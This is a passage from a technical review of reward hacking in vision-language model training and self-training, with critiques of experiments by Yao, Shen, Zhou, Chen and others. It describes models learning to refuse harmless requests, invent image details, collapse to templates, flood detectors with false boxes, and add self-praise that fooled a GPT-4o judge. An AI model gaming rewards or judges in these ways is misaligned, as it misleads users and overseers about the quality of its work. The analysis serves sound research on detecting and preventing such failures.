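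Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses and 426 of them are hacks, so the RHR is 42.6%. If the reward rose for 400 of the responses and 200 of those are hacks, the NRFR is 50%. Of the other 600 responses, 226 (37.7%) are hacks, so hacks are more common among the responses whose reward rose.

Yao and colleagues found an NRFR above the RHR in both the 2B and 32B models, with either the outcome-only or the answer-aware reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures. The NRFR does not quite prove this, because it can include cases in which the fine-tuned model's response was already a hack. For example, if the fine-tuned model refuses a harmless request in 30 words and the trained policy refuses it in 10, the shorter refusal gets a reward 0.2 higher because the length penalty is 0.01 per word. It then counts toward the NRFR, even though the fine-tuned model had also refused.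 A direct measure would count only the cases in which a good response became a hack.

Firmer support comes from a separate comparison in which the judge gave scores from 0 to 10 to responses generated before and after reinforcement learning. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's average score fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose.

### Refusals, invented evidence and templates

Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, and one response can show more than one of them.

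The outcome-only reward encourages the model to refuse harmless requests, especially ambiguous ones, where refusing always scores higher than answering. When the researchers added ambiguous requests to training and testing, the 2B model's hacking rate under this reward rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. They attribute the increase to the reward's design, not the requests' difficulty. But difficulty probably plays a part too, because the rate rose by about as much, from 25.5% to 30.6%, with the answer-aware reward, which gives more points for answering ambiguous requests than for refusing them.

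In one example, the policy answered a question about a chart correctly but invented details of the chart to support its answer. A reward that checks only the answer gives this response the full score. A policy can also earn reward from a visual check by naming objects in the picture without saying anything true about them.

**The policy can collapse to a template**, giving the same stock response whatever the image and the request. The researchers provoked this with an extreme reward that gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else.

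A smaller experiment with charts shows that the problem extends beyond refusals. Yao and colleagues rewarded the 2B model only for using the right format. Its reward rose by a factor of 4.7, but its accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1.

### What better rewards and larger models changed

The table gives the hacking rate on the 320 clear-cut test requests:

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, with keywords |
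|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Answer-aware rewards lowered the rate at every size, probably mainly because of the overlap with the reference response. The points for refusing and answering would still have favored refusal once the probability of risk exceeded 36%, nearly the same threshold as before.

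Larger models also hacked the reward less, but with the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses still scored lower than the ones it had given before reinforcement learning. The answer-aware reward reduced this share to 26.4% and raised the average score by 0.22 points.

Yao and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, and they did not compare the judge's decisions with human ones. With 320 requests, a rate of about 25% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points from the choice of requests alone. The 17-point drop for the 2B model is far larger than that. The drop for the 32B model is about 20 responses and is less certain by itself, although it fits the pattern at the other sizes.

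The judge may also favor the answer-aware policies because of their style. Qwen3.5-397B wrote the references in both the training and test data, and the judge reads the test reference before deciding. A policy rewarded for using the reference's words may learn a style that the judge treats as the standard. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a needless refusal is easy to recognize in any style.

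### Does a visual check need a reliable verifier?

The keyword check was meant to improve the reward, but the hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with it. For chart questions, Yao and colleagues instead used Qwen3-VL-235B as the verifier. It checked each response's claims against the image during training, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that visual checks help only when the verifier is reliable.

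This is plausible because the keyword check has obvious loopholes. A response earns credit for the word "knife" whether it correctly says the knife is on the table or wrongly puts it in someone's hand. It can also lose points for a correct detail that the list omits.

But the experiment does not establish the claim, because the two verifiers worked on different tasks, and that difference could explain the opposite results. The effects are also small, with the keyword check adding between 7 and 11 hacks among the 320 responses. All four model sizes moved in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they all answered the same requests, so their results are not independent.

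The chart result has another weakness, because the same VLM was the verifier in training and the judge in the evaluation. The policy could have learned what that model accepts, including wrong answers. A third model or a group of people would have been a better judge.

It is also unclear whether the extra hacks on the safety task had anything to do with visual evidence. Yao and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to insert words from the list. But the judge's printed definition of a hack covers only various kinds of refusal and generic answers, not invented visual details. A fair test would use both verifiers on the same task, count false visual claims separately, and evaluate the results with a judge that wasn't used in training.

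### Three algorithms and one bad reward

Yao and colleagues used the extreme template reward to compare GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. All three sample a group of responses to each request and compare their rewards.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses in the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

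Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. If one of four responses earns 5 points and the others earn −1 each, RLOO gives the high-scoring response a value of +6 and the others −2. GRPO gives them +1.7 and −0.6. An unusually high reward therefore has more influence in RLOO.

DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) modifies GRPO. Both algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of a token, but DAPO allows larger increases than decreases, so unlikely tokens have a better chance of becoming common. It also skips groups in which every response earned the same reward.

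With the template reward, GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at the three model sizes tested, and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers do not know whether they can trust the reward, and advise against RLOO.

A simpler reading of these results is that any algorithm that learns quickly will look bad, because the template reward credits only refusal. In the 2B runs, RLOO reached high rewards fastest and GRPO was the slowest. GRPO may be less exploitable, or it may just have had less time to reach the same point. Comparing the policies at equal reward would help distinguish these explanations.

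The explanation for DAPO is also uncertain. The paper credits DAPO's separate limits for increases and decreases, but the published settings list a single limit of 0.2 and otherwise match those for GRPO.

### An object-detection score that ignored false alarms

Developers often choose rule-based rewards to avoid reward hacking. According to *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), the developers of the text model DeepSeek-R1 for this reason avoided learned reward models on tasks with checkable answers. But rules can also have loopholes, even when they use accurate human annotations.

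In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to find objects in images. Each prompt listed several descriptions, including some that matched nothing in the image, and the model had to draw a labeled box around every object it found. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of how well the boxes match the annotated objects.

The official program for computing this score leaves out any category that has no annotated object in the image. If the prompt mentioned a dog and there was no dog, a false box labeled "dog" cost nothing. The model learned to report everything on the list, often several times. On complete test sets, where each category appears in at least some images, the false boxes did count, and the model did worse than before training:

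| Reward | mAP on COCO | Precision on COCO | Score on OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 56.1 | 25.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| mAP with a penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 31.0 |

OVDEval is a harder detection benchmark that includes misleading descriptions. The penalty multiplies the reward by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of annotated objects}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

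If the model draws twelve boxes for three objects, it keeps a quarter of its reward. Shen and colleagues observed that, under this penalty, the model began to identify which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

In this case, human annotations rather than an AI judge show that the results got worse. The loophole was easy to fix once the researchers had found it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tricks in other work, where models shrank a box to a single pixel or stretched it over the whole image to score better. GUI-G1, a model that locates items on a screen, was trained with an added reward term for the size of the box.

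### When the reward comes from preferences

Yao and colleagues took their rewards from written formulas and, for charts, from the judgments of an existing VLM. None came from a model trained on preference pairs. They argue that the same mismatch arises with human feedback whenever the reward is imperfect, but they did not test this.

The general reasoning should carry over to learned rewards, which also reduce many qualities to one number, so an accurate response and a merely convincing one can get the same score. The measures carry over too, because the NRFR requires only a reward and an independent judge. The hacking rates do not, since they depend on the particular formulas. Anyone who reads the outcome-only formula can see that it encourages refusal, but the flaws of a learned reward model are much harder to find in advance. Some may appear only when the policy starts to write responses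 unlike those in the preference data.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe how training a text model against a learned reward model typically improves its responses at first and later makes them repetitive or overcautious. They found that hacked responses are outliers in the internal representations of their own reward model. They therefore propose tracking the share of outliers and stopping the training when it gets too high. Their experiments used text models, so it remains to be seen whether hacked descriptions of images stand out as clearly.

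Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) provide an example with VLMs in *Generative RLHF-V*. Their reward model takes two responses and outputs an explanation of which is better and a score for each. They trained it by reinforcement learning on preference pairs, with a reward of +1 when it scored the preferred response higher and −1 otherwise. To train the policy, they sampled several responses to each question, had the reward model compare every pair in both orders, and used each response's average score as its reward.

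After the normal two passes over the data in each stage, the policy improved on all seven benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues increased both stages to five passes, the policy began to add long passages praising its own answer. GPT-4o, the judge in the evaluation, tended to accept the praise and gave these responses very high scores. When the researchers deleted the praise and repeated the evaluation, the policy scored lower than the one trained for two passes.

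The praise misled both the reward model and a separate, stronger judge. The researchers suspect that the extra training damaged the reward model's ability to read images, making it rely more on the policy's text. They did not test this, and they extended both training stages at once, so the problem could have come from the reward model, the policy or the combination. This is a single case study, but it shows that a reward learned from preferences can cause the same kind of failure in a VLM as a badly written rule.

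The same paper also reports milder warning signs for ordinary reward models, which output only a score. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with PPO against one of these raised its score on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild from 97.1 to 101.6 and greatly improved its score on one safety benchmark. Scores on the other five benchmarks fell, including MM-Vet v2, which dropped from 67.2 to 64.2. The paper does not show how the reward changed in these runs, so the declines could have causes other than reward hacking.

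### Losing track of the image in long reasoning

Many VLMs now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reward for only the final answer leaves that reasoning unchecked. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three such models at different points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Some reasoning clearly helped, but the benefit then leveled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual details, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was more than 2 points below its peak.

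GPT-5 sorted the mistakes made by one of the models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. In what appears to be 32% of all mistakes, the model had misread the image but would have been right if it had answered at some earlier point. This count is generous, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because the model gets many chances to answer and has to be right only once.

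The researchers call the underlying problem visual forgetting. In the example they plot, the share of the model's attention on the image falls almost to zero as the reasoning gets longer. One example is weak evidence of how common this is, but an intervention supports the explanation. When they inserted the image again at four places in the reasoning, average accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than when they didn't.

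These tests show a weakness that a reward for the final answer does little to correct. They do not show that the reward caused the forgetting, because the researchers studied models that had already been trained to reason, and long text can draw attention away from an image in any VLM. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of the reward's limited effect when they compared a model's mistakes on WeMath, a benchmark of illustrated math problems, before and after GRPO. After GRPO, the model made far fewer reasoning mistakes but about as many mistakes in reading the image.

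### Rewarding perception separately

Both groups responded by testing perception during training. Tian and colleagues' method, VAPO, has GPT-5 write true and false claims about each image without seeing the question. During training, a program cuts the policy's reasoning off at 20 random points, adds one claim at each point and asks the policy whether it is true. If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, and $a_k/T$ is how far into the reasoning the claim appears, the perception reward is

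$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

A claim at the end of the reasoning counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because the model is more likely to have stopped relying on the image by then. The model receives this reward only if its final answer is correct, because without that condition it could score well on the claims by hardly reasoning.

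The resulting 7B model scored 57.4 on HallusionBench. Vision-R1 scored 49.5, or 51.8 when it received the image again during its reasoning. Differences in training could explain some of this gap. A better comparison varied only the number of claims, and average accuracy rose as that number increased from zero (ordinary GRPO) to 20.

PEARL, the method that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues propose, asks about the image before the reasoning begins. GPT-4.1 turns each training problem into a checklist of simple visual questions with short answers, such as a label or a count. The policy answers the checklist five times and earns a reward for correct answers. If every answer is wrong, training skips the main problem. Otherwise, the policy solves the problem as usual, and PEARL multiplies the strength of the update by

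$$\min(\bar{R}_p,\ 0.5)$$

where $\bar{R}_p$ is the share of correct checklist answers.

This gate is easier to pass than its purpose suggests. With four questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 is enough, although the update then has only a tenth of its maximum strength. The update is at full strength even when half the answers are wrong. The checklist also tests the policy's general understanding of an image, not the chain of reasoning that earns the reward. If one solution describes the diagram correctly and another invents a detail but reaches the same answer, both receive the same credit.

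Even so, the method improved results. The table gives average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the researchers added its parts one after another:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.1% |
| GRPO | 44.2% |
| With the checklist reward | 45.8% |
| With looser filtering and no KL penalty | 46.7% |
| With the gate and weighted updates (PEARL) | 47.9% |

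The gate and the weighting account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points gained over GRPO, and the checklist reward for 1.6. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0% to 61.1%, while PEARL raised it to 63.5%. A longer checklist, drawn from a detailed description of each image, covered more of the picture but reduced the 7B model's average to 45.5%. The researchers conclude that the checklist questions should concern details that matter for the problem. This fits Yao and colleagues' view that adding visual information to a reward does not automatically improve it.

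*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) takes the separation further by updating the image encoder according to the checklist answers, and the connector and language model according to the final answer. In ordinary GRPO, one reward updates all three. If the model interprets the picture correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake, the encoder receives the same negative signal as the language model.

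A stronger model has to prepare checklists and claims. Vision-SR1, the method in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), avoids this by having the policy test its own description of the image. The policy first writes the description, its reasoning and an answer. It then answers the question again from the description alone, and earns an extra reward if the second answer is correct. This favors descriptions that contain the information needed to answer the question. But a description could also earn the reward by stating the answer, or by including an invented detail that happens to lead to it. In Zhang, Qiu and colleagues' comparison, Vision-SR1 averaged 37.2% to GRPO's 34.8% at 3B, but 42.1% to GRPO's 44.2% at 7B.

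## Do errors grow when a model learns from its own judgments?

In self-training, a model labels its own training data. It answers a set of questions, judges its answers and trains on the resulting preference pairs, and then the updated model repeats the process. This is cheap and requires no stronger model. But a weakness in the model's vision affects both the answers and the labels, and each round of training could make that weakness worse.

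*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision but can include separate reward models, verifiers and teacher models. Most self-training methods for VLMs use some help of this kind, so the word "self" can be misleading.

### What selection does to errors

Suppose a model writes two answers to each question and then judges them. Each answer has a 20% chance of containing an error that the model can recognize when judging, such as mentioning a dog that isn't in the image, and an independent 20% chance of containing one that it can't, such as misreading a clock.

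If the judge picks the answer with fewer recognizable errors, the chosen answer has an invented dog only when both candidates do, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The clock reading doesn't affect the choice, so 20% of the chosen answers still get it wrong.

A judge could also score the wrong clock time as useful detail and pick the answer that includes it. The chosen answer then avoids the error only when both candidates avoid it, so the error rate rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If training made all new answers resemble the chosen ones, the rates would develop like this:

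| Round | Error that the judge rejects | Error that the judge ignores | Error that the judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 20% | 59% |
| 3 | below 0.1% | 20% | 83% |

Real training changes a model more slowly than this, and real errors are not independent. If long answers contain more errors of every kind, a judge that rejects answers describing dogs that aren't in the image will also remove some answers that misread clocks. The same judge can also make errors grow if it has a bias that favors them, such as one toward long answers or its own style.

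### How well VLMs recognize their own errors

Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether the objects it had invented were in the image, then deleted the ones it now denied. This lowered the share of wrong object mentions from 14.3% to 9.3%, removing slightly less than 40% of the wrong mentions. The model confirmed the rest. The test covered only common objects, which are easier to check than materials or clock faces.

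Models that reason step by step also have trouble noticing mistakes. Ding and Zhang (2025), in *Sherlock*, had a text model change one early step in a VLM's reasoning into an error, then let the VLM continue. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. On MathVista, only about 10% of the continuations contained a word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. Those continuations reached the right answer 28% of the time for the VLM LLaVA-CoT and 64% of the time for VL-Rethinker. Asking the models to review their complete answers did not help, and neither did giving them critiques from other models.

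Ding and Zhang taught a VLM to revise its answers with 20,000 annotated examples, then trained it further on preference pairs that it made itself. The finished model averaged 64.1% on eight benchmarks and 65.4% after revising its answers. A VLM can therefore learn to correct itself, but this one learned from outside examples first.

### A model that labeled its own claims

RLAIF-V also tested its claim-checking method without a stronger annotator. OmniLMM, a 12B model, both wrote the responses and judged the separate claims in them. After four rounds, the share of its descriptions with an invented object had fallen from 19.4% to 4.5%, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V. OmniLMM's score on MMStar, the general benchmark, rose slightly, from 39.7 to 40.9.

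Two features made this run safer than a fully closed loop. A separate language model still prepared the questions about each claim, so OmniLMM only had to answer "yes" or "no". The annotator also seems to have been the original OmniLMM in every round, so training the policy could not make the annotator worse. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a model that learns to write questions about images. The updated model proposes new questions, but the original version rewrites and filters them.

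Errors that are harder to check seem to have persisted. People who looked for every kind of error found at least one in 52.7% of OmniLMM's responses before training and 35.6% afterwards, a relative reduction of about a third, compared with about three quarters for invented objects.

Results also varied widely by question type on a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each response with GPT-4V's. OmniLMM's trustworthiness score rose from 35.5% to 56.6% on questions about relations between things in the picture, but fell from 33.9% to 32.1% on questions that required reading text. A model that misreads a sign will probably misread it again as a judge, which would explain the difference. But there were only 28 text-reading questions, and the score for general impressions of an image did not improve either, for no obvious reason.

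Yu and colleagues report only the final results, so it is unclear when the gains leveled off.

### Three rounds measured one by one

Chen and colleagues do give results for each round of their method, OSCAR, whose name comes from "online self-calibration". It builds a description one sentence at a time. The model writes several possible next sentences, and a tree search explores which of them lead to good complete descriptions. The value of a sentence has two parts:

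$$\text{value} = p_{\text{no}} + g \cdot \frac{q}{10}$$

The researchers ask the model whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image, and $p_{\text{no}}$ is the probability it gives to "no". The model then completes the description and gives it a score $q$ from 0 to 10 for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition. The gate $g$ is 1 if COCO's human annotators marked every object named in the completed description, and 0 otherwise.

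Good and bad branches of the search form preference pairs, and the model trains on 120,000 of them per round with DPO. The updated model then writes and judges the next set. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Model and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, COCO descriptions with an invented object | 49.0% | 32.0% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| 7B, AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 31.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
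| 7B, share of AMBER's objects mentioned | 49.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| 13B, COCO descriptions with an invented object | 44.8% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| 13B, AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 30.3% | 13.3% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| 13B, share of AMBER's objects mentioned | 50.9% | 45.8% | 48.7% | 47.6% |

Hallucination fell in every round, but mostly in the first. On COCO, the 7B model improved by 17.0 points, then 3.4, then 1.0. Both models also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images, so they avoided some errors by saying less. On MM-Vet, the test with open-ended questions, the 7B model's score rose from 32.5 to 34.6 and the 13B model's fell from 37.6 to 36.5.

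OSCAR's gate relies on human annotations, so OSCAR does not test self-judgment alone. Using them probably makes the COCO results look better, because CHAIR checks the same kinds of objects against the same kind of annotations. AMBER is a more independent test.

One round of training with parts of the method removed shows roughly how much the annotations contributed. The 7B model's COCO figure fell from 49.0% to 45.6% with only the model's own sentence checks, to 44.0% with only the gated score, and to 32.0% with both. The model's judgments helped mainly when combined with the outside check. A separate baseline with a simpler search reached 38.4%, which suggests that self-judgment alone could lower the figure below 45.6%, unless that baseline also used the annotations.

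Chen and colleagues compare OSCAR with SIMA, in which the model also grades its own responses. SIMA lowered the 7B model's COCO figure to 40.9% and its AMBER figure to 26.1%, but the model's MM-Vet score fell slightly, to 31.6. Calibrated self-rewarding (CSR), a 2024 method, uses another kind of outside check, combining the model's score for its own text with a separate model's estimate of how well the text matches the image.

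### Can small models find anything to learn from?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that broad self-improvement is currently unrealistic for small VLMs. They had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight responses to each question, ranked the responses with a reward model, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Better reward models improved the results slightly, but training on the human-labeled pairs from their MM-RLHF dataset worked much better.

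They give two reasons. The first is that the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a hard multiple-choice question all eight times, so even a perfect judge would have had no correct answer to choose. If a model is right 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight will be correct for 83% of questions. If it is right 2% of the time, the figure falls to 15%. The second reason is that existing reward models had mostly learned from photographs and conversations, and were poor judges of charts or mathematics.

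The experiment is weaker evidence against self-training than the conclusion suggests. Separate reward models ranked the policy's answers, so the policy did not judge itself. The human-labeled pairs also contained answers from stronger models such as GPT-4o, so the comparison changed both the judge and the quality of the answers. Zhang and colleagues direct their claim mainly at models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but they tested a 7B model. Their results suggest that self-training can run out of useful examples, not that it makes errors grow.

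### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can stabilize a language model that starts out uncertain. In their version, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The model therefore gives higher rewards to responses it was already more likely to produce. With this reward and $\beta = 1$, the exact solution from which DPO is derived squares each response's old probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

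Suppose a bus is red, but the model gives "blue" a probability of 60% and "red" 40%. After one round of learning from its own judgments, the model gives "blue" 69%, then 84% after two rounds and 96% after three. If the model had started with 60% for "red", the same process would have made it more confident in the correct answer.

Fu and colleagues count a round as successful when the model becomes confident in its own likeliest response, so both cases would be successes. Their main result limits how often the model remains unsure after $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

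$$u_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $u_T$ is the share of questions on which the model is not confident, meaning that it gives its most likely response a probability of at most $1 - \delta$. $\kappa_0$ measures the initial uncertainty as the average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response, so a model that gives its most likely responses a probability of 25% has a $\kappa_0$ of 4. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as rounds are added, so the initial uncertainty matters less and less. The other term does not shrink with more rounds.

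The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The ideal policy must be one that the model is able to represent.
- The likeliest response must always have at least some minimum probability $c$.
- It must be ahead of the runner-up by at least a margin $\gamma$.

Image descriptions fit these assumptions poorly. A description of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of about 0.003%, which corresponds to a $\kappa_0$ of almost 38,000. Many wordings of a description are also about equally good, so the margin between the best two can be tiny. Short answers, such as a color or a number, fit the assumptions much better.

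If the encoder produces nearly the same visual tokens for two pictures that require different answers, the model's most likely answer is the same for both. That answer is wrong for at least one picture, and making the model more confident cannot correct the error. The model also often assigns high probability to hallucinations, so a reward for probability would reinforce them.

These problems do not carry over directly to RLAIF-V or OSCAR, whose rewards come mainly from separate questions about the image. OSCAR's shrinking gains resemble the leveling off that Fu and colleagues describe, but their proof does not cover OSCAR's reward.

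### When the judge changes too

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeatedly retraining a reward model on the policy's latest responses can reinforce the errors the policy exploits, even though retraining is normally meant to keep the reward model accurate. They call this alignment collapse. It happens because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, and these responses then make up much of the new training data.

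They trace the problem to a term that ordinary training leaves out. A policy that took future retraining into account would maximize

$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar{g},\, \mathcal{I}(x, y) \rangle$$

The vector $\mathcal{I}$ describes how training on this response would shift the reward model's parameters, and $\bar{g}$ is the direction in which the policy's average reward rises fastest. Ordinary RLHF maximizes only the current reward $r$.

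Computing the extra term exactly is impractical for large models, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it with the change in a response's score between two versions of the reward model. Retraining the reward model on accurate labels tends to lower the scores of overrated responses. Their method therefore treats a falling score as a sign that a response was overrated and makes the policy less likely to choose it.

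In a small simulation, the ordinary policy first moved toward the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected one reached it. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted. In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B was trained for 500 rounds and tested on 817 questions. The corrected version beat the ordinary one in 54.6% of comparisons that were not ties, or 63.2% when the correction could use an outside judge's labels. This shows that the corrected version was better, but not whether the ordinary one got worse over time.

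The analysis assumes that the reward model's loss has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also assumes the new labels are correct and come from outside the model. VLMs can violate both conditions of a healthy loop at once. If the encoder doesn't capture the hands of a clock, the reward model cannot represent a preference for the right time, however good the labels are. And if the model provides its own labels, its score may rise simply because it repeats the same mistake in its answers and its labels.

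The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the dynamics of optimization alone can make a self-trained model worse, so a sound reward may not be enough to prevent it. One way this could happen is seen in OSCAR's training, which resets the reference model to the latest version at the start of each round. DPO therefore limits how far the model moves within a round but not its total distance from the original model.

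### Better answers with worse evidence

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VISIONSI*, studied a different kind of loop, in which the VLM's weights never change. A separate procedure rewrites the prompts and instructions around the model and keeps the versions that work better. The procedure learns from known correct answers rather than the model's judgments, so the experiment doesn't test self-rewarding. It does show how a repeated loop can preserve a shortcut that its feedback does not detect.

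GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts, raised average accuracy by 7.3 points across three VLMs. When Jin and colleagues blurred the images completely, 3.8 points of this gain remained. For Qwen3.5-2B, the gain was 7.2 points with the original images and 7.1 with the strongest blur.

In one example, the model was asked what an articulated bus was made of. It answered "metal" with both the original prompt and the improved one. With the original prompt, it drew a box around the bus as its evidence, and the box overlapped the correct region by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the improved prompt, it drew the box around a bicycle. When the researchers blurred the image slightly, the model changed its answer to rubber or plastic with the original prompt, but kept answering "metal" with the improved one. The improved prompt had given "metal" as a sample answer to questions about materials.

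In this pattern, which Jin and colleagues call evidence drift, answers become more accurate while the model gets worse at pointing to the relevant part of the image. The 3.8 points are not all harmful, because a prompt can also help by explaining the expected answer format, and that help does not depend on the image. The boxes are only the model's report of its evidence, so a wrong box does not prove that the model ignored the right region.

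Their remedy, VISIONSI, adds a reward for good evidence without requiring people to draw boxes. The model receives the correct answer and marks the region that supports it. The method then tests that region by blurring. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer:

$$r = \max(\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{all blurred}},\, 0), \qquad m = \frac{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{region blurred}}}{r}$$

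Here $r$ measures how much the answer depends on the image, and $m$, limited to between 0 and 1, measures how much of that dependence comes from the marked region. If the log-odds are 2.0 with the original image, 0.5 with the whole image blurred and 0.8 with only the region blurred, $r$ is 1.5 and $m$ is 0.8. A new prompt gets extra credit when its boxes overlap the region. The extra credit grows with both values and is zero if blurring the whole image makes no difference.

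Adding VISIONSI to GEPA raised average accuracy by 8.3 points and box overlap by 10.8 points across four VLMs. The model's own choice of relevant region helped here because the method tested it against the image before rewarding it.

### Have errors grown in VLMs?

Persistent errors are well documented. LLaVA-1.5 judged most of its hallucinated objects to be present, and more than a third of OmniLMM's responses still contained an error after four rounds of self-labeling.

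There is less evidence that errors grow. The closest example is the policy from *Generative RLHF-V* that learned to praise its own answers during extended training. Its reward model rewarded the praise, as in the last column of the table of invented error rates, but was separate from the policy. VLMs tend to overrate their own captions, which could have the same effect in a self-rewarding loop. OSCAR's three rounds showed no growth in hallucination, though human annotations helped prevent it.

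Chen and colleagues' comparison also included STIC, another self-training method. After LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained with STIC, 35.8% of its AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, up from 31.2%. But the share of its object mentions that were wrong stayed at 7.6%, and it mentioned more of the objects in the images. The model probably made more mistakes because it said more, not because it had become less accurate.

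Another model's text can do more damage than a model's own. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 descriptions from three sources:

| Source of the descriptions | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | Object mentions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unselected | 30.6% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, selected by OSCAR | 15.4% | 4.5% |
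| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 9.2% |

The model barely changed when trained on its own unselected descriptions, but its share of faulty descriptions doubled when it was trained on those of the stronger Qwen3-VL. Wrong mentions rose much less, which suggests that a good part of the doubling came from longer descriptions.

The model did not necessarily inherit these errors from Qwen3-VL. In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly described a computer mouse, a green glass object and a floor lamp, but the LLaVA model trained on its descriptions instead described a mirror, a poster and a blue wall that were not in the image.

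Preference labels can pass on a model's weaknesses more directly. RLAIF-V worked less well for LLaVA-1.5 when the smaller OmniLMM provided the labels instead of LLaVA-NeXT. Still, the pairs that OmniLMM labeled for itself in its first round also reduced hallucination in four other VLMs, in some cases more than in OmniLMM. These results compare overall error rates, so they can't show whether a policy copies particular mistakes. A direct test would collect false claims that the annotator accepts and check whether the policy makes them more often after training.

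## How far can the reported improvements be trusted?

Most claims that preference training reduces hallucination are based on either a language model grading the answers, as on MMHal-Bench, or a program counting mentions of objects that aren't in the image, as CHAIR does. Both methods are practical to run on every new model, but they can show much larger improvements than people would find.

### MMHal-Bench and its judge

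Sun and colleagues wrote the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench to cover eight question types, such as counting and spatial relations, for each of 12 groups of objects. They designed the questions to make the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate. This puts LLaVA at a disadvantage in later comparisons, because other models have partly different weaknesses.

The judge, GPT-4, receives the question, the model's answer, a list of object categories in the image and a reference answer written by a person, but not the image itself. Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. They checked this on two models, including the 13B LLaVA. Since they had picked questions that LLaVA got wrong, a judge that called every LLaVA answer a hallucination would also have agreed with people most of the time.

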